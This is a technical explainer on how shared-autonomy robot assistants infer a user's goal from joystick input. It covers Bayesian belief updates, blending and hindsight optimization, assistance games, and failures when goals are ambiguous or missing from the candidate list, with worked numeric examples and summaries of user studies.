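# How assistants that infer a user's goal go wrong when goals are ambiguous or misspecified

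## How an assistant infers a goal and acts on it

In shared autonomy, a person and an autonomous system jointly control one machine, such as a robot arm. This arrangement lies between teleoperation, in which a person controls a robot through a joystick, keyboard or similar device, and full autonomy, in which the robot does the task alone. In a common design, the software estimates the person's goal from their actions, which researchers call goal inference. It then adds its own motion toward the estimated goal.

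In the standard case, a person steers a robot arm toward one of several objects on a table. Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, put a canteen, a block and a glass in front of a robot and had ten people pick up each of them with a pair of joysticks. One stick moved the hand horizontally, the other moved it up and down, and a button closed it. In a second experiment, 23 people used a commercial assistive arm to position a fork over a bite of food. The arm had six degrees of freedom and the joystick only two, so participants controlled two at a time and pressed a button to switch between three modes. Direct control without assistance is slow. Interviews cited in the paper found that owners of assistive arms generally do not try to eat with them because it takes too much effort.

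The robot could take over much of that effort, since it can locate the objects and plan a grasp for any of them. But the useful motion depends on which object the user wants. Turning the wrist to suit the cup may be wasted work, or worse, if the user wants the canteen. Sometimes the sensible solution is for the user to name the object aloud. Javdani and colleagues give two reasons for not relying on this: many goals form a continuum (where to put a cup down, how large a bite to cut), and earlier studies suggested that requiring explicit commands makes the collaboration less effective. The robot already receives joystick input, which carries information about the goal. It can also give some help without knowing the goal, such as keeping the arm off obstacles, and some later systems replace goal inference with empowerment, a measure of how much a person's actions can influence the states they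 end up in.

Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Control/Autonomy*, trace the term "shared control" to NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory in the early 1970s, where engineers working on space operations built systems that observed an operator's inputs, inferred the desired task and took control actions to suit it. "Shared autonomy" appeared about twenty years later, with the German space robotics experiment ROTEX, and the review treats the two terms as interchangeable. Hagenow and colleagues also counted 195 papers on the subject from 2020 to 2024 in three general robotics venues. Of these, 22 centred on inferring intent or goals and 32 on blending the operator's input with the system's. Assistive robots were the largest application, with 49 papers. Among the papers that tested more than two people, the median number of participants was ten, so the results of individual user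 studies call for caution.

### From input to motion

*Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) breaks the problem into three parts: determining which goals are plausible in the current scene, inferring which of them the person has, and turning the inferred goal into motion.

The candidate set is the list of goals the assistant considers possible. In the standard design, a programmer fixes this list beforehand, for instance as the positions of all nearby objects. The assistant considers only these goals when it infers what the user wants and acts on it, so the list has to include the true goal.

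Next comes a model of how a person would act for each candidate goal. Nearly all the work in this area uses some version of the noisily rational user model, which makes a person exponentially less likely to choose an action the more it costs for their goal:

P(actions | goal) ∝ exp(−β × cost)

Here β, the rationality parameter, sets how closely actions follow the goal in the model. At β = 0, every action is equally likely whatever the goal, so the assistant learns nothing from the user's actions. As β grows, the model gives more probability to the lowest-cost actions for a goal, so deviating from them becomes stronger evidence against that goal. Designers often fix β by hand, though some methods estimate it to measure how well a goal explains the input. The cost can be path length or a function learned from demonstrations. Fu and colleagues use the angle between the user's joystick command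 and the motion the robot would make for that goal.

The sign ∝ leaves out a correction for distance. A distant object needs a long path however well the user steers, and this alone should not make it a less likely goal. *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2012) derives the correction. Under a simplifying assumption about the cost, the model scores each goal by the detour, which is the cost of the movement so far, plus the cost of the lowest-cost path from the current position to the goal, minus the cost of the lowest-cost path from the start. A goal becomes unlikely when the user's movement would be a roundabout way of reaching it.

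Bayes' rule then turns the model into a belief, the probabilities the assistant assigns to the candidate goals:

new belief in a goal = P(actions | goal) × old belief in it ÷ the sum of the same product over all candidates

The division makes the probabilities sum to one. For example, the hand starts at the near edge of a table, with a block 40 cm straight ahead, a cup 40 cm ahead and 30 cm to the right, and a canteen 40 cm ahead and 30 cm to the left. The assistant initially gives each object a one-third probability of being the goal. The user then moves the hand 15 cm in a straight line toward the cup. The cost is path length, and β = 0.2 per centimetre.

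| Object | Shortest path from the start | Shortest path that includes the 15 cm | Detour | exp(−0.2 × detour) | New belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 50.0 cm | 50.0 cm | 0.0 cm | 1.000 | 67% |
| Block | 40.0 cm | 44.4 cm | 4.4 cm | 0.414 | 28% |
| Canteen | 50.0 cm | 63.0 cm | 13.0 cm | 0.074 | 5% |

Dividing each of the three values in the fifth column by their sum, 1.488, gives the belief. After another 15 cm in the same direction, the belief is 94% for the cup, just under 6% for the block and 0.2% for the canteen.

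These figures depend heavily on the β and the starting belief that the designer chose before the user touched the joystick. The first 15 cm would put the cup at 99% with β = 1, but at only 43% with β = 0.05. With β unchanged, if the assistant had started with 60% on the block and 20% on each of the others, perhaps because this user usually picks up the block, the same 15 cm would leave the block ahead of the cup, 54% to 43%.

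A cruder method uses no model and picks whichever object is closest to the hand. After the first 15 cm, it picks the block, although the user has moved straight toward the cup from the start. Dragan and Srinivasa compared the two methods on recordings of eight people teleoperating a robot with their arm movements. The method that used the path identified the right object for significantly more of each movement than the one that used only the current position. The target was always the farther of two objects, which favoured the path method, but the researchers estimated that it would still have done better after correcting for this.

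Finally the assistant has to act. Many systems follow a scheme called predict-then-act: they wait until one goal is likely enough, then help toward that goal alone. The rule that decides how much of the executed motion comes from the robot and how much from the user is the arbitration, and its most common form is a weighted average:

action = (1 − α) × user input + α × robot action

The weight α is the robot's share of control, from 0 (the user in full control) to 1 (the robot in full control). Suppose the hand has covered its 30 cm toward the cup and the user now pushes straight ahead at 10 cm per second, while the robot's own motion would go directly to the cup at the same speed. At α = 0.5, the hand moves forward at 9 cm per second and to the right at 3 cm per second. At α = 0.1, it moves right at only 0.6 cm per second, and the user will have to do most of the correcting. Fu and colleagues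 keep α at 0 until the belief in one goal passes 0.8, then set it to 0.1, which they chose to be low so that the person can always override the robot.

Dragan and Srinivasa show that the formula covers systems that take over completely near the target, systems that hold the hand to a set path and systems that push it away from obstacles, each with a different choice of α and of the robot's action. They also prove that, except in contrived cases, a blend cannot trap the user in a spot that no input can escape. One such case is a robot that always pushes directly against the user, with α set to cancel the input exactly.

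Blending can turn two safe plans into an unsafe one, because nothing checks the average itself. If the user steers left around a vase and the robot plans to go right, the average may hit the vase. Javdani and colleagues therefore have the robot take the user's input into account before choosing its own action, weighing all the goals by their current probabilities. They use an approximation called hindsight optimization to make this computable. In either design the cycle then repeats, 50 times a second in their system.

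### Assistance games

In an assistance game, a human and a robot act in the same environment and share one reward, but only the human knows what that reward is. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) formally defines the game as a set of states, a set of actions for each player, a rule for how the state changes, and a reward function R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the state, the human's action, the robot's action and a parameter θ. Both players know how likely each value of θ is at the outset, but only the human observes the actual value. Both try to maximise the same expected sum of rewards over time.

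In the table example, θ is the name of an object, but it could also describe how fast the arm should move. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which θ describes the tests that a piece of software has to pass. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies the simplest version of an assistance game. In each round, the human observes θ and acts, the assistant sees the action but not θ and responds, and both receive the reward.

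*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) presents an earlier, similar model, in which an assistant helps an agent whose actions are visible but whose goal is hidden. It treats the person as part of the environment, as the robot-arm systems above do, whereas the assistance game treats the person as a player who may have a reason to teach the assistant about the goal.

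In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a human makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth 0.52 and a staple 0.48. A human who ignores the robot makes two paperclips. The robot has no reason to expect such a mild preference, so it concludes that paperclips are worth much more and makes 90 of them, for a total of 47.84. If the human makes one of each instead, the robot infers that the two are worth about the same and makes 50 of each, for a total of 51. The human gives up 0.04 in the first step and gains 3.2 in the second. A model that assumes people simply pursue their goals as efficiently as they can will misread someone who is trying to be informative.

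One result in the 2016 paper simplifies the designer's task, because the best robot strategy needs to track only the current state and the belief over θ, not the rest of the history. Finding that strategy is still hard. Fern and colleagues proved that choosing the optimal help is PSPACE-complete, which means it has no known efficient solution, even when the outcome of every action is certain. For the repeated game, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than about 63% of the reward of the best joint strategy, unless RP and NP, two complexity classes that most computer scientists believe to be different, turn out to be equal.

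These are worst-case results and do not rule out useful assistants. Laidlaw and colleagues count early shared-autonomy systems as small assistance games, with around ten possible goals or fewer. Their own assistant helps people build houses in the video game Minecraft, where the number of possible goals exceeds 10^400. It reduced the number of building actions a simulated user took per house from about 200 to 158, and significantly reduced the number for real players too. They stress that such an assistant needs an accurate model of the human, because one that misunderstands how people communicate may do badly with real users.

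### Ambiguity, misspecification and other errors

Suppose there is also a spoon on the table, directly behind the cup and 70 cm from the start, and the user wants the spoon. The first 30 cm of the movement are the same as before. If the spoon is on the assistant's candidate list, it ties with the cup at 48% each, and a sensible assistant will hold back or do something that serves both goals. If the spoon is missing from the list, the assistant gives the cup a probability of 94%, the same as it would for a user who wanted the cup.

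With the spoon on the list, the assistant faces goal ambiguity, meaning that the evidence so far fits several candidate goals about equally well. Leaving the spoon off is misspecification, an error in the assistant's assumptions in which the true goal or reward is missing from its hypotheses or its model of the user is wrong. Ambiguity is visible in the assistant's belief as probability spread over several goals, and more input often resolves it, but misspecification may not be visible there at all. Bayes' rule updates a goal's probability by multiplying it, so a goal that starts at zero stays at zero, and more input can make the assistant more confident of the wrong answer.

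Ambiguity can persist even when the list of possible goals is complete and the user steers perfectly. Dragan and Srinivasa derived one such case, a tie between goals that lie in a line. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) states the general point that an action equally likely under two goals gives the robot no information about which of them is the true one. Assuming a more rational user does not resolve the ambiguity. As a result, help usually comes late. In the feeding experiment of Javdani and colleagues, a predict-then-act assistant was active only 31% of the time on average.

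An assistant with a wrong model of the user can infer the wrong goal even when the right one is on its list. In the earlier example of the table without the spoon, a user who wants the cup might move forward first and then sideways, as people often do when the joystick controls only some directions at a time. After the user moves 30 cm straight ahead, the assistant assigns a probability of 84% to the block and 8% to the cup. If its threshold is 80%, it would start pulling toward the block. Dragan and Srinivasa saw a similar habit in their study, where some participants moved one joint of the arm at a time.

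The assistant can also identify the right object and still optimize the wrong reward. For example, a cost function that measures only path length ignores whether a full cup stays upright. Javdani and colleagues found signs of a similar problem in their grasping experiment. One participant, who preferred the blending method, sometimes pushed against the robot's motion. The researchers recomputed how the robot would have moved had it known the true object, and the participant's input opposed that motion too. They concluded that the cost function probably did not capture how this person wanted the task done.

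The remaining error is choosing the wrong level of assistance. In the earlier example, suppose that after the hand has moved 30 cm toward the cup, the user steers toward the block while the robot still pulls toward the cup at the same speed. At α = 0.5, the two pulls almost cancel sideways, and the hand travels forward between the objects. At α = 0.1, it keeps heading roughly for the block. But when the robot's guess was right, α = 0.1 corrected the user by only 0.6 cm per second.

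## When the user's actions fit several goals

A predict-then-act assistant has to wait longer before it can help when there are more candidate goals, but whether the user would move differently for each goal matters much more. If two goals call for the same movement, the wait can last until the hand reaches one of them. The robot can still act in the meantime, because some movements are useful for several goals at once.

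### How long the assistant has to wait

Suppose there are N candidate goals and the assistant starts with the same belief in each. Every time the user moves, Bayes' rule multiplies the ratio between the true goal's probability and a rival's, so the logarithm of this ratio grows by addition. Let d be its average growth per second, which measures how much evidence the movement gives for the true goal over each rival. After t seconds, each rival's probability is e^(−dt) times that of the true goal. Since the probabilities sum to one,

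belief in the true goal = 1 ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × e^(−dt))

The belief reaches 80%, the threshold that Fu and colleagues use, when (N − 1) × e^(−dt) has fallen to 1/4, which happens at

t = ln(4(N − 1)) ÷ d

| Evidence per second (d) | 2 goals | 10 goals | 100 goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 s | 3.6 s | 6.0 s |
| 0.5 | 2.8 s | 7.2 s | 12.0 s |
| 0.1 | 13.9 s | 35.8 s | 59.8 s |

Going from 10 goals to 100 adds only 2.4 seconds to the wait when d is 1, because the wait grows with the logarithm of the number of goals. But dividing d by ten makes the wait ten times as long. The assistant therefore takes longer to distinguish two goals that look alike (d = 0.1) than a hundred that are easy to tell apart (d = 1).

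Real lists of goals include both similar and distinct rivals, and the wait depends mostly on the rival most similar to the user's goal. Suppose there are 100 goals, and d is 1 for 98 of the rivals and 0.1 for the remaining one. The wait is then 13.9 seconds, and removing the 98 distinct rivals would shorten it by less than a hundredth of a second.

In the noisily rational user model, d comes from the costs. Tung, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Environment Design for Reliable Shared Autonomy with Probabilistic Guarantees*, write the relation out: with equal starting beliefs, the logarithm of the ratio is β times the difference between the two goals' costs. If the cost is path length and the user heads straight for the true goal, this gives

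d = β × speed × (1 − cos θ)

where θ is the angle between the two goals as seen from the hand. In the table example from the previous section, with β = 0.2 per centimetre and the hand moving at 10 cm per second, the cup and the canteen are 74 degrees apart at the start and d is 1.4. The cup and the block are 37 degrees apart, and d is only 0.4. For small angles, d shrinks with the square of the angle, so halving the angle leaves a quarter of the evidence.

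With only two objects on the table, both 50 cm from the hand and 10 degrees apart (about 9 cm from each other), d starts at 0.03. At that rate the assistant would need 46 seconds to reach 80% belief, but the movement takes only five. The angle between the objects widens as the hand approaches, so the assistant gets most of its evidence near the end. Its belief passes 80% when the hand has less than 2 cm to go, and by then the user has done nearly all the work.

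With a lower threshold, the assistant would start helping earlier but guess wrong more often. *MindZero* (2026) describes this trade-off for a helper in a simulated grid world that watches someone put together two coloured blocks. The helper can do less if it infers the goal late, but helping toward the wrong goal and then changing course can waste a lot of time.

The formula also assumes that evidence arrives steadily, but real joystick input is noisy, and the ratio can drift the wrong way for a while. Tung and colleagues therefore require the true goal's average lead over each rival to exceed a certain number of standard deviations of the noise. To keep the chance of a wrong answer below 5%, the lead has to be 1.6 standard deviations with two goals, 2.5 with eight and 3.3 with a hundred, so the number of goals again matters fairly little.

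They then apply the result to the layout of the objects instead of the software. People tend to put similar things together, such as two kinds of tea bag, and this makes d small for exactly the goals that the user has to choose between. A search program moved and turned the objects to make the hardest pair of goals as distinct as possible. In simulations with two to eight objects, the assistant identified the right object at least as often in the optimized layouts as in random ones. The size of the gain with eight objects is unclear, since accuracy rises from 25% to 54% in the paper's table and from 67% to 97% in its text. Even the best layout for eight objects did not satisfy the condition for the 5% guarantee. The user was also simulated, and few people will want to rearrange their belongings for a robot. Still, the result supports the derivation's implication that the layout can make a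 goal hard to identify even when nothing is wrong with the inference.

### Goals in a line

If θ is zero, d is also zero, and the formula gives an infinite wait. Dragan and Srinivasa found this case in 2012 by taking their participants' recorded movements and moving the object each participant had not been reaching for.

Take the cup and the spoon behind it again, at 50 and 70 cm. After 30 cm straight toward both, the detours are

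cup: 30 + 20 − 50 = 0

spoon: 30 + 40 − 70 = 0

This tie lasts until the hand passes the cup, whatever the value of β, because the best path to the spoon runs through the cup. Each centimetre past the cup adds 2 cm to the detour the user would be making if the cup were the goal. With β = 0.2, the spoon therefore has 80% of the belief shared between the two once the hand is 3.5 cm past the cup.

People do not move in straight lines, though, and a small deviation makes the farther goal seem more likely. If the hand is a distance y to the side of the line and has r left to travel along it, the deviation lengthens the remaining path by about y²/(2r). The increase is larger for the nearer goal because its r is smaller. For example, a user who wants the cup might swing out to take it by the handle, so that the hand is 45 cm along the line and 5 cm to the side. This adds 2.1 cm to the path to the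 cup but only 0.5 cm to the path to the spoon. With β = 0.2, the evenly split belief shifts to 58% for the spoon. With β = 1, it shifts to 83%, and an assistant with an 80% threshold would start pulling the hand past the cup just as the user was about to grasp it.

Dragan and Srinivasa note that people make similar mistakes. Someone crossing a crowded room to talk to a person at the back often gets stopped on the way by others who think they are the ones being approached.

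They suggest a starting belief that favours the nearer goal when goals line up. If the cup starts out three times as likely as the spoon, the swing toward the handle brings the spoon's probability to only 62% even with β = 1, which is below the threshold. But a user who does want the spoon now has to reach further. With β = 0.2, the hand must go 6.2 cm beyond the cup before the spoon's probability reaches 80%. A starting belief can reflect which mistake is more common or more harmful, but it adds no information about what this user wants today.

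A second signal can help distinguish the goals. If two signals are independent given the goal, their contributions to d add up, so a glance at the spoon counts even when the hand's movement is uninformative. In *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks*, Genua, Tabasso and colleagues (2026) similarly combine the operator's gaze with the motion of the arm. They then set the robot's autonomy according to the entropy of the belief about the goal, which is zero when one goal has all the probability and highest when all goals are equally likely. Participants reported feeling in control and having a low workload.

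### Helping several goals at once

The tie between the cup and the spoon matters only if the robot has to pick one, since the hand must move the same way to reach either. Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, turned this observation into a general method. The robot chooses the action with the lowest expected cost over all goals, weighted by their current probabilities, without ever selecting a single goal.

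They model the task as a partially observable Markov decision process, a planning problem in which part of the situation is hidden and the planner has only probabilities for it. Here the hidden part is the user's goal. An exact solution would have to consider every way the belief might develop as the user keeps steering, which is not feasible for continuous motion. Hindsight optimization replaces it with a much easier calculation:

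expected cost of an action = sum over goals of (belief in the goal × cost of taking the action now and then doing what is best for that goal)

The inner cost is easy to compute because it is calculated for a known goal. If an object can be grasped in several ways, the robot uses the lowest cost among them. In the experiments, the robot also assumed that the user would stop steering and let it finish the job. This is plainly false, but it means the robot doesn't have to predict the user's future inputs. The robot then moves in the direction that lowers the expected cost fastest and repeats the calculation at the next instant.

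When the cost function is simply distance, this direction is the sum of the pulls toward each goal, where each pull is as strong as that goal is probable. In the table example, the cup, the block and the canteen each have a probability of one third. The sideways pulls of the cup and the canteen cancel out, but all three objects pull forward. The sum is 87% as strong as the pull of a single certain goal, so the robot helps at nearly full strength before the user has given any sign of which object they want. A predict-then-act assistant with an 80% threshold would do nothing until the user had moved the hand 21 cm toward the cup.

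Suppose instead that the hand is exactly between two objects, so moving toward one takes it away from the other. If the robot gives each object a 50% probability, the pulls cancel and it stays still. At 80% and 20%, it moves toward the likelier object with 60% of full strength. Here the method works much like ordinary blending, with help that grows in proportion to the gap between the two probabilities. It can do better only when some movement brings the hand closer to both objects.

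Users also noticed that the robot can keep moving without their input when the goals are equally probable. If the user lets go of the joystick in the table example, the belief stays at one third for each object, but the hand drifts toward the block because that position has the lowest average distance to the three objects. To an observer, it would wrongly look as if the robot had concluded that the user wants the block.

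The method's weakness is the step "then doing what is best for that goal", which is calculated as if the robot will know the goal from the next instant on. As a result, the estimated cost is never higher than the true cost, and information has no value in the calculation. Suppose a small movement would make the user react and so reveal the goal, but would add one unit of cost. Since the calculation already treats the goal as known from the next instant, the movement only adds to the estimated cost, even when the hand is stuck between two objects and the user is doing nothing.

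Javdani and colleagues argue that their robot does not need to seek information about the user's goal, because the user's constant steering already provides it. When the best actions for two goals differ, the user's next input tends to favour one of them, and the robot updates its belief. When the best actions are the same, the robot does not need to distinguish the goals. To seek information, the robot would have to move its hand to where the user's choices would differ most, and earlier research suggested that people find it frustrating when a machine uses them as a source of answers. Other systems do choose actions to disambiguate the user's goal.

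That defence depends on people continuing to steer, and they have a reason to stop when the help is good. It worked reasonably well in the two experiments below. Many participants in the feeding experiment gave little input while the robot was moving the fork toward all the bites, then steered when they had to choose one.

### The two teleoperation studies

The grasping experiment, first reported in 2015, compared hindsight optimization with predict-then-act blending. Ten participants, all with experience in robotics, each picked up all three objects once with each method, without being told how either worked. With hindsight optimization they were significantly faster and moved the joysticks less, and the advantage was largest in the trials that took longest with blending.

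Participants also felt significantly less in control with hindsight optimization. On a scale from 1 (preferred blending) to 7 (preferred hindsight optimization), their average rating was 2.9. With ten people, this preference was not statistically significant, but the researchers had expected people to prefer the faster method, hindsight optimization. One participant had learned to work faster with it but still disliked "feeling it has a mind of its own". Some of those who preferred it had adapted by letting the robot do most of the moving and pushing the joystick only to correct it. One never used the joystick's forward axis because the robot was already heading toward all three objects.

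The feeding experiment was a harder test, because participants had to point the fork down before lining it up with a bite. Javdani and colleagues excluded one of the 23 participants, who had not understood the instructions. They compared four methods, with five trials each: direct control, blending, hindsight optimization, and a fully autonomous robot that picked a bite regardless of the user's wishes.

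Blending did poorly. It was inactive for 69% of the time and took 29.4 seconds on average to start helping, whereas the whole movement took 18.5 seconds on average with hindsight optimization. People had to turn the fork at the beginning, when blending was inactive, so the help arrived after they had finished the tedious part. Compared with direct control, blending reduced joystick movement but did not significantly change the success rate, completion time or number of times people switched between control modes.

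Hindsight optimization beat both blending and direct control on all of these measures, though its lead over blending in success rate was barely significant (p = 0.0498). Eight of the 22 participants never had to switch modes with it. Unlike in the grasping study, people liked it significantly more than blending, even though they again felt less in control. A plausible explanation is that people had more to gain from giving up some control in the feeding task. Grasping required little rotation, and blending supplied it near the object, when it was useful.

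The fully autonomous robot was the fastest of the four, but participants tended to rank it below direct control, and one complained that it "did not account for the marshmallow I wanted".

The comparison with blending needs some caution because the blending method did not use the Bayesian belief to decide when to help. Its confidence depended on the distance to the nearest target and was zero beyond a fixed limit. The 69% partly reflects that choice, and a threshold on the belief might have started the help sooner. It would still have had to work with several bites on one small plate, where d is low.

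One failure in the feeding study came from positioning errors rather than an ambiguous goal. The camera and motors sometimes placed the fork slightly off the bite. Participants who noticed tried to correct it, but the robot kept moving the fork back. It had identified the right bite but had the wrong coordinates for it, so it pulled harder toward the wrong spot as it became more certain of the goal. Some participants corrected the position anyway, and the researchers think this is why the success rate was slightly, though not significantly, higher than with full autonomy. They suggest detecting such a struggle and reducing the robot's help.

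Another experiment in the same 2017 paper shows that assisting for all goals can also take longer. Twenty-eight people tied ribbons around four boxes while a robot across the table stamped the boxes, avoiding whichever one the person was working on. A predict-then-act robot committed to a box once its belief in the person's next box reached 50%, and kept to that choice until it had finished stamping. A robot using hindsight optimization kept adjusting. It never came within 8 cm of the person's hand, which counted as a collision, whereas the predict-then-act robot did so 0.4% of the time. But the job took 65.9 seconds with hindsight optimization and 60.6 seconds with predict-then-act, partly because committing to one box allowed a better motion planner.

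Later work supports using the whole belief. In *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms*, Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2026) return to blending, but a neural network sets α from the probabilities of all goals, the robot's position and the obstacles around it. They train the inference and the choice of α together, so that errors in the final movement also correct the belief. When the goal was highly uncertain, their system improved completion time by 23% over methods that handle the two steps separately.

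They also prove, under certain assumptions, that the best α falls as the belief becomes more spread out. One assumption is that a clearer belief makes extra help more valuable. This does not hold when every goal calls for the same help, as in the example of the three objects ahead, where the robot helps at nearly full strength with no information about the goal. A second result of Farhadi and colleagues covers that case. The loss from not knowing the goal grows with the square of how far the best α for each goal lies from the compromise, and it is zero if all goals share the same best α.

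### When there are more goals than anyone could list

The robot-arm experiments had three objects or three bites of food, while the Minecraft assistant of Laidlaw and colleagues (2025) has to infer which of more than 10^400 possible houses the user is building. For that many houses, the waiting-time formula gives 922 seconds at d = 1, or about 15 minutes. The wait is surprisingly short because it grows with the logarithm of the number of goals, but an assistant that waited that long would still be useless, since people building alone in the paper's tests had finished 80% of the house after 10 minutes and 95% after 20.

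The assistant only needs to know what belongs in the next spot, not which house the user wants. The state of the Minecraft game is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions, and the assistant's neural network estimates, for each position, the probability of each of ten block types, one of which is air. The reward is +1 for every correct placement or removal and −1 for every incorrect one, so placing a block has a positive expected reward as soon as it is more likely right than wrong, even if the rest of the house is unknown. Some jobs require very little knowledge. Once the user has outlined the foundation, the assistant can dig it out whatever will later stand on it, just as it can move toward three objects that all lie ahead. Decorations require more specific information, so the assistant has to wait before placing them.

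Such an assistant was difficult to train. The researchers first tried PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm that learns from the rewards alone. The resulting assistant built nothing useful, and the best of several modified versions contributed 7% of the house. The researchers attribute this to noisy rewards, which depend on the human's actions as well as the assistant's, and to the fact that a sensible guess about an unknown house is often wrong. Because the goal is ambiguous, most blocks that the assistant places early in training are mistakes, so it learns to stop placing blocks before it has worked with a user.

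The AssistanceZero algorithm learns prediction separately from action. One part of its network estimates the goal, and another predicts what the human will do next. A search procedure adapted from AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, then uses both predictions to try out sequences of actions. The search includes the human's likely responses and updates the estimate of the goal after them, so it can take into account that the assistant will know more later, which hindsight optimization does not. The search matters mainly in training, however, since the finished network did just as well without it. A version that saw only the current state of the building, and not the history of actions, contributed nothing.

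With the simulated human that best matched real players, AssistanceZero built 26% of the house and saved the human about 65 of 245 building actions. An assistant trained to imitate a human expert built only 3%. In a separate test, 16 people each built one house repeatedly, with different assistants and without any. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for an expert human player. The human expert did not know the goal either, so AssistanceZero was still missing some of what the players' actions revealed.

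Participants were particularly impressed by how the assistant responded to corrections. If it built the walls too high and the player broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the others. The player can undo a wrong block with one action, and the assistant learns something about the rest of the house from that correction. Guessing early is therefore much less risky than it is for a robot arm, which may knock over a glass.

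The result also depends on the kind of goals involved. The houses came from a collection that people had built in Minecraft. The assistant was tested on houses it had not seen in training, but they had walls, roofs and symmetries like the others. A few blocks of a wall therefore make the rest easier to predict. If the target were a random arrangement of blocks, watching the player place one would reveal nothing about its neighbours, and the assistant could not help with them. So ambiguity can still matter, even though the assistant succeeded with 10^400 possible goals. In the terms of the derivation, the structure of the houses keeps the evidence high for the decisions the assistant has to make.

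Even a set of 10^400 goals is closed, because every goal in it is an arrangement of ten block types in a fixed grid. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) argues that standard assistance games require the set of goals to be specified in advance and cannot represent a goal that emerges during the interaction. In an open-ended conversation, the user may not have settled on a goal when the assistant starts to infer one.

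## When the user's goal is not on the list

In the previous section, the true goal was always among the assistant's candidates, even when there were 10^400 of them. In a home, the user will at some point want something the designer did not list. The assistant then assigns all its probability to wrong goals, and it can become almost certain of one.

### Certainty about a wrong goal

Suppose the assistant knows two goals, and the user's movement so far has an excess cost of 10 for the first and 14 for the second. The excess cost is the detour from the first section, for any cost function and not only path length. With β = 1 and equal starting beliefs,

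belief in the first goal = e^(−10) ÷ (e^(−10) + e^(−14)) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−4)) = 98%

But neither goal explains the movement. Under the model, a user would be about 22,000 times less likely to move like this than to take the best path if they wanted the first goal, and 1.2 million times less likely if they wanted the second. Because Bayes' rule divides by the sum over the listed goals, the resulting probabilities depend only on the difference of 4 between the two costs, not on their size. The model would also assign 98% to the first goal if the user moved straight to it, with excess costs of 0 and 4.

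The same thing happens in the table example if the user heads straight for the cup but the cup is missing from the list. The list now contains only the block, straight ahead, and the canteen, to the left. With β = 0.2 per centimetre, the assistant's belief in the block is 85% after 15 cm and 96% after 30 cm. Meanwhile, the detour the user would be making to reach the block grows from 4 cm to 14 cm. The belief rises even though the movement fits the block less and less well, because the movement fits the canteen even worse.

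In *SARI*, Jonnavittula, Mehta and Losey (2022) tested a Bayesian assistant on a real robot arm. It knew two possible goals, one of them a notepad, but the user wanted to open a drawer next to the notepad, which was not a goal it knew. Both the notepad and the drawer were in front of the robot, so the help was useful at first. By the time the user turned toward the drawer, the assistant was assigning more and more probability to the notepad. The user steered toward the drawer while the robot pulled back, and they deadlocked. *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (Belsare, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that existing methods failed and frustrated users when the list of possible goals was wrong or unknown.

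A higher threshold only delays the mistake, since the probability assigned to the wrong goal keeps rising as the user moves. Hindsight optimization has the same weakness, because a goal with 98% probability determines nearly all of the robot's motion.

One could add "something else" to the list, with a fixed excess cost of, say, 6 for any movement. The assistant would then give it a probability of 98% when the listed goals have excess costs of 10 and 14, and less than 1% when they have excess costs of 1 and 5. But small errors add up over a long movement, so a fixed cost that works for the first few seconds would later lead the assistant to conclude that almost everyone wants something else. The assistant needs a measure of fit that accounts for the length of the movement.

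### Estimating β for each goal

In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) pointed out that a robot can track its uncertainty about which hypothesis is correct without ever checking whether any of them is. They proposed that it also estimate its "situational confidence", meaning how well its hypotheses explain what the person does. Their robots learned from demonstrations and physical corrections, where the hypotheses may leave out a feature of the reward. In *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021) applied the idea to a list of goals and called the result Confidence-Aware Shared Autonomy.

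Instead of fixing β by hand, their method estimates it separately for each goal. Let n be the number of time steps so far multiplied by the number of dimensions in which the user can act. Leaving out factors that do not depend on β, the noisily rational user model gives approximately

P(movement | goal, β) ∝ β^(n/2) × e^(−β × excess cost)

The exponential is the usual penalty for an indirect movement, and it gets harsher as β rises. The factor β^(n/2) grows with β, because a high β concentrates the probability on nearly direct movements and makes each of them more likely. The β that best explains the movement is therefore high if the user moves almost directly to the goal and low if the user wanders.

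To find the best β, take the logarithm, (n/2) × ln β − β × excess cost, and set its slope to zero. The slope is n/(2β) − excess cost, so

β = n ÷ (2 × excess cost)

Zurek and colleagues then give the user a share of min(1, 1/β), which leaves the robot with

α = 1 − min(1, 1/β)

Suppose n is 12, for example after four time steps with a hand that moves in three dimensions. Three pairs of excess costs that produce the same belief then lead to very different amounts of help:

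| Excess costs of the two goals | Belief in the first goal (β fixed at 1) | Estimated β for the first goal | Robot's share α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 5 | 98% | 6 | 0.83 |
| 3 and 7 | 98% | 2 | 0.50 |
| 10 and 14 | 98% | 0.6 | 0 |

The robot gets no control once the excess cost reaches n/2, which is 6 here. Under the same approximation, n/2 is the average excess cost the model predicts for a user with β = 1, so the robot helps only people who move more efficiently than that average. Unlike the fixed cost for "something else", this limit grows with n, so it allows more waste in a long movement than in a short one.

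The assistant still uses its belief to choose which goal to help with, and inserting the estimated β into Bayes' rule does not correct that belief. With excess costs of 10 and 14, and ignoring some smaller correction terms, the first goal still gets a probability of 88%. The repair works because the robot's share no longer depends on that probability.

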